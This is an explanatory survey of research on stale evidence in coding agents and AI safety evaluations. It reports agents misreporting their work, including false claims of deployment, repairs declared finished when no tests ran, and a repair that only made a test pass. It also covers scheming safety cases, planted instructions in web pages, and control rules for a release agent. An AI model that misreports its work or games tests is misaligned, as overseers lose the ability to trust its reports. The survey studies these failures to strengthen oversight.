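Review approvals can also go stale. A reviewer approves a proposed change, the agent pushes one more commit, and the approval may still be showing when somebody merges. GitHub lets a project dismiss approvals when new commits change the proposal, and it can also require that somebody other than the last person to push approves the latest version. Dismissal means reviewers have to approve again even when the new commit only fixes a typo. It also misses the discount fault, because Y's own edits are the same before and after X merges. Y's code was correct when the reviewer approved it, and a change in another file made it wrong.

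### Tying a claim to the values it depends on

File boundaries are a poor guide to what a behavior depends on. A file may hold a hundred prices, and changing one doesn't affect code that reads another. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) presents a memory for coding agents that tracks individual values. It stores claims such as "this function matches its specification" and ties each one to the content that somebody checked by recording the identity and digest of every value or piece of logic the behavior uses.

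In the price-table example, `price_for("base")` and `price_for("vip")` both read their rates from one table in `rates.py`, under the names `BASE_RATE` and `ACTIVE_RATE`.

1. The software follows each name to the entry behind it, which is `RATE_TABLE["base"]` for the first function and `RATE_TABLE["vip"]` for the second. Without this step, a change to the entry could go unnoticed because the name stays the same.
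2. An agent checks both functions against the first version of the specification. EA-Graph stores one claim with a digest of the base rate, 0.10, and another with a digest of the VIP rate, 0.80.
3. A second version arrives with the same base rate, but the supplier has left out the VIP rate.
4. EA-Graph computes the digests again. The base claim is still fresh, so its outcome is **unaffected**.
5. The VIP claim is stale, and there is no new value to check it against, so its outcome is **unprovable**.

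If the second version had contained a new VIP rate of 0.75, the outcome would have been **affected**, and the agent could have checked the function against the new rate. A system that compared whole files would have withdrawn both claims.

"Unprovable" is a separate outcome because the agent can't settle the claim with further work. A system that offers only "affected" and "unaffected" forces the agent to guess. The missing rate doesn't make the code wrong, so EA-Graph decides separately whether to keep the code. In the example, it keeps 0.80, the last verified rate.

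EA-Graph also stores the strength and freshness of evidence separately. Strength can be proven, partial or unknown, and freshness can be fresh or stale. A conclusion is only as strong as the weakest fact behind it, and anything a language model suggests starts as partial. If any fact behind a conclusion is stale, EA-Graph withholds the conclusion, however strong the evidence was. With a single confidence score, a proof about last month's code and a guess about today's might both get 0.6, and a reader couldn't tell whether to rerun the proof or look for better evidence.

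The design has the same weakness as a build cache. If a behavior reads a value that is missing from its anchors, that value can change unnoticed and the claim will still be treated as valid. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose building two lists independently, one by analyzing the source code and one by recording what the agent consulted, and comparing them. In one test session, an agent that made this comparison unprompted found a shared helper function that no earlier session had anchored.

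### What the anchors changed for two models

Hsu and colleagues tested a reduced version of EA-Graph on seven generated projects, each with 96 behaviors. The agent maintained a TypeScript copy of a Python program that it could read but not run. It then received a new version of the Python program without any change history. About eighteen data definitions had new values, one behavior had two steps in a different order, and three definitions were missing. The agent had to label every behavior as unaffected, affected or unprovable.

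Comparing whole files would have flagged about 88 of the 96 behaviors, but only about 17 were affected or unprovable. An agent that trusted file-level warnings would therefore have rechecked about 71 behaviors unnecessarily.

Each agent worked with anchored claims, with prose notes stating that each behavior had passed and where, or with no record. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged behaviors that should have been flagged) with recall (the share of behaviors that should have been flagged that the agent did flag). A perfect score is 1.

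| Record | Claude Haiku 4.5: median (range) | Claude Sonnet 5: median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored claims | 1.000 (0.364 to 1.000) | 1.000 (1.000 to 1.000) |
| Prose notes | 0.270 (0.000 to 0.815) | 0.971 (0.718 to 1.000) |
| No record | 0.286 (0.000 to 0.410) | 1.000 (0.694 to 1.000) |

With Haiku, the smaller model, anchored claims beat both alternatives in all seven projects (p = 0.0156 for each comparison, the lowest value that seven pairs allow). Prose notes had no detectable benefit, presumably because they recorded that a check had happened but not which values it had used. Sonnet often scored perfectly without anchors, so its differences were not statistically significant. It used the TypeScript copy as a record of the old values and worked out the changes from it. Its two lowest scores came from sessions that relied on compiled files from an even older version, which the researchers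 had failed to remove.

The anchored sessions needed little judgment, because the software computed the correct list and the agent only had to report it. Agents did so in 13 of 14 sessions. In the other, Haiku argued against most of the list and kept only 22% of the behaviors it should have flagged. Identifying the lapsed claims also didn't guarantee a successful repair. In another session, Haiku labeled everything correctly but then rewrote the data file so badly that the program's score on a hidden test suite fell from 520 to 0 out of 576. The generated projects also suited the method because their values were simple and easy to trace, whereas real projects often compute names and settings at run time.

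The wording of the task also affected the scores. In an early prompt, agents had to identify which behaviors were affected by a change in "something they depend on". Agents took this to mean whole files, and their median score with anchors was 0.67. After the researchers told agents to judge by the specific values each behavior uses, the median rose to 1.000 with the same software and model.

### A pass for the wrong reason

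Anchors and digests show that a result belongs to the current code, but not that it supports the conclusion an agent draws from it. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) examined 118 attempts by two open models, Qwen3-Coder and Devstral Small 2, to repair 31 known faults. It counted a repair as supported only if the agent had changed the code and declared the task finished, the latest result for each of two named tests was a pass tied to the digest of the final source code, and both tests passed again afterward.

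One repair met all these conditions and still failed to fix the fault. In the web framework Django, a wrapper object passes text to an output such as the terminal. Outputs often hold text briefly, and a program calls `flush()` to send it immediately. The fault was that calling `flush()` on the wrapper did nothing. The test writes a message, calls `flush()`, writes a second message, and checks whether the underlying output ever received a flush.

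Qwen left the wrapper's `flush()` broken and added a flush to every write. The two writes then produced the event that the test looks for, so the test passed. Gao cleared the record of events after a write and called `flush()` again, which separated the real repairs from the accidental pass:

| Code | Named test | `flush()` after clearing the record | Output that has no flush function |
|---|---|---|---|
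| Original | fails | fails | works |
| Official fix | passes | passes | works |
| Qwen's repair | passes | fails | breaks |
| Devstral's repair | passes | passes | works |

Qwen's repair also broke outputs that had worked before. A stronger binding would not have caught either problem, because the test result was genuine, current and about exactly the right code. The test was too weak to show which call had caused the flush.

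Agents can also overstate a result they have read correctly. In another experiment, Gao gave two models records of test runs and asked for a verdict, the facts behind it, and a conclusion no broader than the tests allowed. The models delivered 122 of 128 verdicts, all correct. But 16 of the answers misreported facts and another 11 drew conclusions that were too broad, leaving 95 fully correct. Scoring only the verdicts would not have detected the 27 flawed answers.

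Sometimes no test runs at all. In one of Gao's cases, Devstral's edit broke a function that the test runner needs in order to start. Both test suites ended without a result, and the agent declared the fault fixed. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes a less visible case in the project pyflow, whose instruction file for agents gave a test command for a folder that had since moved. The command found no tests. Agents had used a second program, `tail`, to shorten the output, and the shell reported that `tail` had succeeded instead of that the test command had failed. In 19 of 40 runs with the outdated instruction, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its repair tested nothing.

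The harm was small in that study. Agents usually noticed the problem, found the right folder and fixed the bug, using about two extra tool calls per run. None corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would meet the same problem. A verifier can guard against empty runs by requiring the names of the tests that passed instead of relying on a command's success status. An in-toto test result can hold those names.

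### When the workspace changes during the task

Evidence that was valid when an agent collected it can become outdated before the agent finishes. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how coding agents handle this. The benchmark saves the complete state partway through a repair, and the agent continues from that point twice, once with nothing changed (Clean) and once after a relevant change (Shifted), such as a colleague's edit, a new requirement or an observation that has gone out of date. Both runs share the same history, so a failure only in the Shifted run probably comes from the change, though the models' randomness also plays a part. The benchmark has 120 scenarios of 12 kinds, with the change introduced at nine different points in each.

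All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35% of Clean continuations and 24.79% of Shifted ones. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 62.01% and 18.33%, respectively. When GPT-6 Astra succeeded in a Clean continuation, it also succeeded in the Shifted twin only 30.2% of the time.

No system ever succeeded in both continuations when evidence was stale. Success requires passing every applicable check, including one that the agent collected fresh evidence after the change. In a scikit-learn task, GPT-5.6 Sol regained access to the current evidence, edited the code and did not look at the evidence again. The original tests passed, but the run failed because the agent made no fresh observation and its edit went beyond the permitted scope. The result shows that agents don't refresh evidence as the benchmark requires, but some of their code may still have been correct.

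A Django task shows why the additional checks are useful. A colleague added a new function while the agent was working. The agent used it at first, then removed it while fixing the original fault. All 39 original tests passed because none of them covered the colleague's function. A release gate that reran only those tests would have approved the deletion.

Huang and colleagues also tried to help five of the systems by announcing the change, supplying the current state, and deleting the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the rate of success in both continuations by 6 to 9 percentage points, to between 11% and 18%. Of the three steps, deleting the old conversation helped most for four of the five systems, so old observations probably mislead agents even when newer ones are available. Raising the token budget above four million per continuation helped little.

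### Reports that credit evidence to the wrong version

People usually learn about an agent's tests from its closing report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 339 false or unsupported claims from such reports in real conversations between developers and agents. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. In 28 of the 339 cases (8.3%), the agent had attributed real work or evidence to the wrong thing, and in 12 of those 28 it was the wrong version.

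In one case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check was genuine, but its output showed an older commit, and the new build had not started. In another, an agent reported that its fix was already in a pull request, but that pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. A program could have caught either error by comparing two commit identifiers.

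Of the 339 claims, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, and such overstatements are harder to check by comparing digests. One agent, for example, tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real service and reported that it should start normally, but the plug-in hung as soon as the user tried it. The data cover only errors that users noticed and agents admitted, so they probably underrepresent errors that are hard to notice.

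To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues checked a separate random sample of 435 reports against the agents' own records. They found at least one unfaithful claim of some kind in 162 (37.24%). They also built a detector from GPT-6 Astra and their list of error types, which found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model given only a simple question found 60%. A detector like this could screen reports, but it would miss about one unfaithful claim in eight, so a release gate should still check the test records.

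### Choosing what to recheck

An agent that inherits many old claims may not have time to check them all. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests which claims language models check when they can check only a few. The model inherits six one-line memories, each linked to its source record, and may open two of those records before making a business decision. One memory is a warning that a certain discount lost customers and should not be used again. A later record withdrew that ban, and the model would see the withdrawal if it opened the source. A competitor then cuts its prices, which makes the discount attractive.

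In the main experiment, six models opened the source of the ban in only 20.1% of episodes. When the memory contained the same good news about the discount but no ban, they opened the source in 66.9%. The models seem to have treated a ban as settled and so not worth checking. When a later record had withdrawn the ban, they followed the outdated memory in 77.3% of episodes.

Nakayashiki then replaced one of the model's two choices with the source of the ban. Decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Ten further models from other organizations showed the same pattern, with a rise from 92 to 247 out of 250. The models could use the correction when they saw it, so the failure was in choosing what to open. The choice depended strongly on the budget:

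| Records the model may open | Chance of opening the ban's source if choosing at random | How often models opened it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 17.0% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 88.7% |

A one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that contain a limit on one of the actions under consideration made models' decisions match the current record more often. In a set of memories with three such limits, matching decisions rose from 16 to 150 out of 150. Showing the date of the latest source record next to each memory made no measurable difference, and a similar instruction to prefer the oldest memories changed nothing.

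The test's design partly explains that result. The model could make two checks and there were three limits, so a model that followed the instruction and chose limits at random would have checked the right one two times in three. The outdated limit was also the one that blocked the tempting action. In a project where the outdated claim is a permission, such as "this library is safe to use", the same instruction could steer the agent away from checking it. A more general rule would be to start with the claims that would change the decision if they were false. This rule is an inference from the study, and nobody has tested it in this form.

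For code, software can do much of the work of choosing which claims to recheck. A program can compare the stored digests of every claim without a model, as EA-Graph does, so the agent does not have to limit how many it compares. The agent then has to prioritize only among the claims whose content has changed, which take work to re-establish. An agent about to release commit A could start with the stale claims about payment and login and leave those about page colors until later.

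### What it costs to run everything

Skipping a test makes sense when the expected loss from skipping it is less than the cost of running it:

p × L < c,

where p is the probability that the skipped test would have failed, L is the loss if the fault reaches users, and c is the cost of the run, including the delay. If a run costs $2 and a missed fault costs $10,000, skipping is worthwhile only when p is below 0.0002, or one in 5,000.

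If the list of inputs were complete and the test were deterministic, p would be zero. In practice, p is mostly the probability that the list is incomplete, which a team can estimate by occasionally running the skipped tests. If n skipped tests all pass, and their failures would be independent, the team can be about 95% confident that p is below 3/n. Showing that p is below 0.0002 would take 15,000 such passes. A large project might collect that many in a few days, but a small one might never do so and would be better off running its whole suite.

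Gao's repairs show some of what a narrow selection of tests can miss. On a fault in the testing tool pytest, both models wrote a repair that passed the two named tests but broke a common way of looking up warnings. On a Django fault, Qwen's repair passed both of its named test suites but changed the order in which related records appear. Existing tests outside the selection detected both regressions, so running the wider suite would have been enough to catch them. Because the study's purpose was to find misleading passes, these two cases don't show how often they happen.

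The sensible amount of testing also depends on what comes next. While an agent is still editing, a wrong pass wastes a few minutes, so cached results and a small selection of tests are reasonable. Before a release, L is much larger and a full run happens only once, so the release service should require every test to run on the exact merged commit with the cache turned off. If a test fails in that run although none of its recorded inputs has changed, and fails again when repeated, the key is missing an input, which the team can then add.

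## When a safety evaluation stops applying to a changed system

A program can check whether most of the inputs to a software test have changed. A safety evaluation of an AI agent depends on many more things, including the agent's instructions, its tools and the people watching it, and nobody has a complete list. Suppose a security team spends a week trying to trick the release agent into publishing unapproved code, and fails every time. The company then lets the agent publish small fixes on its own. A month later, an engineer gives the agent a web browser. The team's report is genuine and has not expired, but the team tested an agent that could not read web pages, where an attacker might plant instructions.

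### Valid evidence and applicable evidence

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates two properties that the word "current" usually runs together. Evidence is valid while it is authentic and in force. It is applicable while the system and its surroundings meet the conditions under which the evidence can support a claim. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

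Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, X_t),

where X_t is the relevant state of the agent and its surroundings at that time.

Shajari gives the example of an agent that improves its own harness. An evaluation of harness version 17 stays authentic and unexpired after the agent moves to version 18, but it no longer applies if the move changed something the evaluation relied on. The evaluation would still apply if the evaluators had declared a scope that includes this kind of change.

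Checking a signature and an expiry date shows only that the report is valid. To show that it applies, a verifier has to compare the conditions in the report with the running system, so the report has to state those conditions. The distinction also affects what the company can do next. If the security team finds a bug in its scoring, the report supports nothing, but if the harness has changed, the report is still good evidence about version 17, and the company can rely on it again by going back to that version.

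### Working out permissions again after a change

Zhang and Zhang's transition envelope determines which changes in an agent an approval survives. Shajari's design, assurance-conditioned authorization, also keeps track of why the agent had each permission, so that software can work the permissions out again:

1. A monitor reports a change, and the software looks up which evidence depends on whatever changed.
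2. It checks whether each affected piece of evidence is still valid and applicable.
3. It works out which claims the remaining evidence supports, such as "this agent trades safely without supervision".
4. A policy turns those claims into permissions, which can never exceed a ceiling set by the person who authorized the agent.
5. If the permissions have changed, a counter called the epoch goes up by one. The last checkpoint before an action takes effect refuses anything authorized under an earlier epoch.

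For example, an order authorized in epoch 41 may be waiting in a queue when the agent's trading limit falls and epoch 42 begins. The checkpoint rejects the order, and the agent has to request authorization again under the new limit.

Losing one piece of evidence need not cost the agent all its permissions. Shajari gives three ways to respond when an agent has changed itself, which a company can also combine. For the release agent's move to harness 18, they might look like this:

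| Response | What the agent may do now | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed requalification | prepare releases, which a person then publishes | a new evaluation before the agent publishes alone again |
| Selective continuity | keep running tests, but not publish | a record of which evidence supports which permission |
| Evidence-scoped continuity | everything it could do before | an evaluation that explicitly covers this kind of change, and a policy that accepts it |

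Evidence-scoped continuity disrupts work the least, but it gives developers a reason to declare a wide scope. Someone other than the developer should therefore check that the evaluators tested enough variations to justify that scope.

Shajari tested the design on a trading agent with a simulated broker. Based on evidence from normal market conditions, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000. Shajari then moved the market outside those conditions without changing the model, prompt, tools or credentials. The evidence was still valid but no longer applied, so the software cut the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading. The agent could then only propose practice orders for a person to approve. The software restored the agent's original permissions when the market returned to normal.

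Given the same evidence and change, a more risk-tolerant policy still allowed live trading with a $5,000 limit. The evidence therefore doesn't determine how much authority is reasonable, and somebody has to choose the policy. In another test, changing a dashboard's color theme correctly left all permissions unchanged.

These scripted tests of one application show that the software follows its rules, but they did not include the harness example. The rules also work only if a monitor detects the change and somebody has recorded which evidence depends on what changed. Two well-known engineering failures suggest that meeting these conditions is the hard part.

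### Ariane 5 and the flight path of Ariane 4

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course at an altitude of about 3,700 meters, broke up and exploded. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, states that the rocket behaved normally for 36 seconds before both of its inertial reference systems failed. These units measure a rocket's position and movement. The full report, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the failure to software carried over from Ariane 4:

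1. A routine that aligned the units before launch kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 4 had needed this, but Ariane 5 did not.
2. The routine converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which can be no larger than 32,767.
3. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the value became too large to convert.
4. The error shut down the backup unit and, a fraction of a second later, the active one, which ran the same software.
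5. The main computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over.

The engineers had known that such conversions could fail. They had protected four of the seven vulnerable values but not the other three, to limit the load on the processor. They reasoned that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For horizontal speed, that reasoning depended on the rocket's flight path. A digest of the software would not have revealed the fault, because it lay in using the same code on a different rocket.

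Several people could have noticed the error. The project partners had the new flight path but agreed to leave it out of the requirements for the guidance units, so the units' supplier had no specification to test against. The engineers who tested the whole system could have caught the error by running real units on the new flight path, but they used simulated units. After the accident, a simulation with the actual software and flight data reproduced the failure.

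### The 737 MAX and a function that grew

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the system itself changed while its surroundings stayed much the same. MCAS, a flight-control function, automatically pushed the nose down in certain maneuvers by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. The early design worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, then move it again. A single faulty sensor could trigger it. This happened on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

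The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, reported in 2019 that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessment as MCAS changed. The assessment's conclusion depended on how far and how often MCAS could move the stabilizer, and on how quickly pilots would counter it. The US National Transportation Safety Board also found that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' responses to unwanted stabilizer movement had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time.

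Boeing's engineers knew that they had widened the function's authority, so they were best placed to reopen the assessment. The regulator also had a chance to do so, because its flight-test staff knew about the change, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found, although key certification engineers said they did not. In both accidents, some people knew the new fact and others relied on the old analysis, but no procedure required anyone to compare the two.

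### Tracing a changed premise through a safety case

Safety engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. When a premise changes, they review every claim that depends on it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for assessing each proposed change, updating any evidence it affects, and approving the whole case again. EA-Graph automates a small version of this process for values in code.

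Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model shows how the tracing works. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines the argument, which in outline runs:

- **Claim:** the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming when DeepMind uses it internally.
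- **Premise 1:** to cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
- **Premise 2:** this model lacks at least one of the two.

DeepMind supports premise 2 with tests. It supports premise 1 partly by arguing that ordinary oversight has kept human employees from doing severe harm, unless they were exceptionally skilled.

Suppose a new version of the model is more aware of its situation. This weakens the support for premise 2, but the claim survives if the new version still lacks stealth. Now suppose the company stops reviewing the model's code changes. This weakens premise 1, because the comparison with employees assumes similar oversight. Checking the argument's premises would reveal this problem, but repeating the tests would not, because the scores would stay the same.

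A premise can also fail when the system has not changed. The reviewers dispute premise 1 by citing the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The outage involved no stealth, yet it caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. If an accepted change can cause severe harm without stealth, accurate tests of a model's stealth are weaker evidence about severe harm than the argument requires.

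Tracing works only if the case defines what it covers. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included memory, tools and safeguards, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Without a definition, nobody can determine whether the case still applies once the model is given long-term memory. The reviewers therefore recommend that a case include a separate argument about which observed behavior would make it invalid. They consider this especially important because the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers deliberately improve to make the product more useful.

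A "dynamic" safety case connects the argument to a running system, so that new data can reopen a claim before the next scheduled review. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a pattern for systems that keep changing. Each claim has a versioned scope, and measurements taken in operation serve as indicators for particular claims, raising an alert when they cross a threshold. Evidence has a timestamp and an automatic link to earlier versions. For the release agent, one indicator might be how often the release service refuses its requests. A sudden rise would reopen the claim that the agent respects withdrawn approvals.

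Such indicators detect only problems that show up in the data. An alert about refusals would not reveal that the agent had learned to publish by another route. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) therefore combines monitoring with reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever somebody identifies an unanticipated risk. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* adds a gradual rollout, because engineers may be unable to predict the full effect of changing a machine-learning component. Deciding when to update a safety case after deployment still requires some judgment, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed this as a question that needed research.

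### What an evaluation should name

A verifier can check whether an evaluation applies only if the report describes what the evaluators tested. For a language model or an agent, that takes at least seven details:

| Detail | Why a change can alter the result |
|---|---|
| Model version | further training can add abilities or weaken refusals, even under the same product name |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | a new instruction can permit something the old one ruled out |
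| Tools and harness | a browser or long-term memory gives the agent new ways to act and to receive planted instructions |
| Safeguards | filters on inputs and outputs may be on in one product and off in another |
| Interface | a website and a developer interface may use different prompts and safeguards |
| Elicitation effort | more attempts, more computing time or better prompts can bring out abilities that a quick test misses |
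| Date | the facts, the attacks and the testing methods all change |

Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get a model to show what it can do. It matters most when the result is negative, because the model may have failed only because the evaluators did not try hard enough. Anthropic (2026) reports that in a 2024 review it found some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that these tests had substantially underestimated its models. A reader who knows about the omission can judge whether Anthropic was right, and can discount the result later, when better techniques become standard.

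A test result may not apply to ordinary users if the test used a different interface from theirs. Suppose a nonprofit tests a chatbot before an election by asking it how and where to vote, and many of the answers are wrong. The developer replies that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit answers that it got similar results on the public website.

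The developer can accept that the chatbot gave these answers and still question whether the evaluation applies, because the answers may not represent what voters see. The nonprofit's reply addresses that objection directly, and if the results are comparable, missing safeguards explain little of the error rate. However, the two interfaces could make different mistakes and still have similar error totals. The cleanest check would be to ask both interfaces the same questions and compare the answers one by one. Both tests should run on the same day, because a correct answer about a registration deadline can be wrong a week later.

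### Rules for repeating evaluations

The European Union has the most detailed public rules on when an old evaluation needs replacing. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it run light tests at trigger points they choose in advance, such as a certain amount of training, a new development stage or wider user access. They carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, but need not repeat parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

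Each developer also sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, much as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommend. The same chapter of the code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, requires developers to update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the explanation. One possible ground is an advance in testing methods, so an evaluation can lapse even if the model hasn't changed.

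The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July relies more on a regular schedule. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that covers all its publicly deployed models, and analyzes a single model between reports only in certain cases.

| | EU code | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that trigger new work | a material change in the model's abilities, tools or use; a serious incident or near miss; better testing methods | a public model significantly more capable than those already analyzed, or an internal one with significantly greater risks of certain kinds |
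| Regular interval | six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | three to six months |
| Deadline after a change | before release, if the developer made the change deliberately | at public deployment, or within 30 days of identifying such an internal model |
| Who decides whether a change is large enough | the developer | Anthropic |
| Who judges the result | the developer, with the report going to the AI Office | the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and an oversight trust |

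The code and Anthropic's policy would probably treat the release agent's new browser differently. The code lists access to additional tools as a possible reason to update the report, and a developer that deliberately adds a tool must finish the update before release if the change is material. Anthropic's policy has no separate trigger for tools. Unless Anthropic judged that the browser made the model significantly more capable or riskier, it could wait to cover the change in the next Risk Report, which must discuss noteworthy changes in safeguards.

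Other developers also let results carry over. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a new evaluation when a significant change in how people can use a model means that an earlier report no longer reasonably applies. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, if a model scores below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests are also below the dangerous level.

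Under all of these rules, the developer first decides whether a change matters, and it bears the burden if the change does. The EU code provides some check on this by giving the AI Office the full report, and Anthropic's policy does so by letting the oversight trust request an outside review. Neither gives outsiders a list of every change the developer considered too small to report. Such a list would take little effort to keep, and an auditor could check a sample of it.

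### How far a result can carry

DeepMind's rule is sound if its alert threshold leaves enough room for improvement between tests:

alert threshold + largest gain before the next test < dangerous level.

Suppose the dangerous level is 80 on some scale, and models gain at most 5 points a month. The alert threshold has to be below 65 if tests are three months apart, and below 50 if they are six months apart. The largest possible gain is hard to know. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required a buffer of this kind, but Anthropic reported in 2024 that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

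In the same review, Anthropic reported finishing one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its staff had used the time to improve elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. That is a reasonable trade if the tests improve, since a rushed test that misses an ability gives false assurance until the next one. But a longer interval needs a larger buffer, which better elicitation doesn't provide.

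Small changes can also add up. If a developer compares each release only with the one before and ignores differences of up to 2 points, ten releases can add 20 points without triggering a full evaluation. The EU code limits this drift by requiring a developer who treats a new model as "similarly safe or safer" to compare it with a reference model that has itself been through a full assessment. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for harm to occur, the new model must score no higher on relevant light tests, and there must be no known difference that would materially increase the risk. The exception is models that were on the market before the code appeared, which can serve as references without a full assessment.

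Repeating everything after each change would be impractical. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took six people about one day a week for three months, even without rerunning DeepMind's tests. A team that updates its agent every week would release a dozen more versions before such a review ended. Fixed intervals can also waste effort, because staff write new reports on unchanged models instead of examining ones that have changed. The EU code's exemption for models whose abilities have not changed is therefore sensible, provided somebody has checked for new uses and better testing methods.

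Reusing old test results is most dangerous when the harm would be severe and hard to undo, and when the change affects something the original test relied on. The release agent's browser is such a change, and the agent's power to publish may allow that kind of harm. The company could have a person approve each release until the security team has repeated its attacks through web pages, which might take days rather than months. It would not need to repeat its tests of the release service. Those tests showed that the service refuses any commit without a matching approval, no matter who makes the request. They still apply when the agent gets a browser or a new model, as long as the service and the ways to bypass it stay the same.
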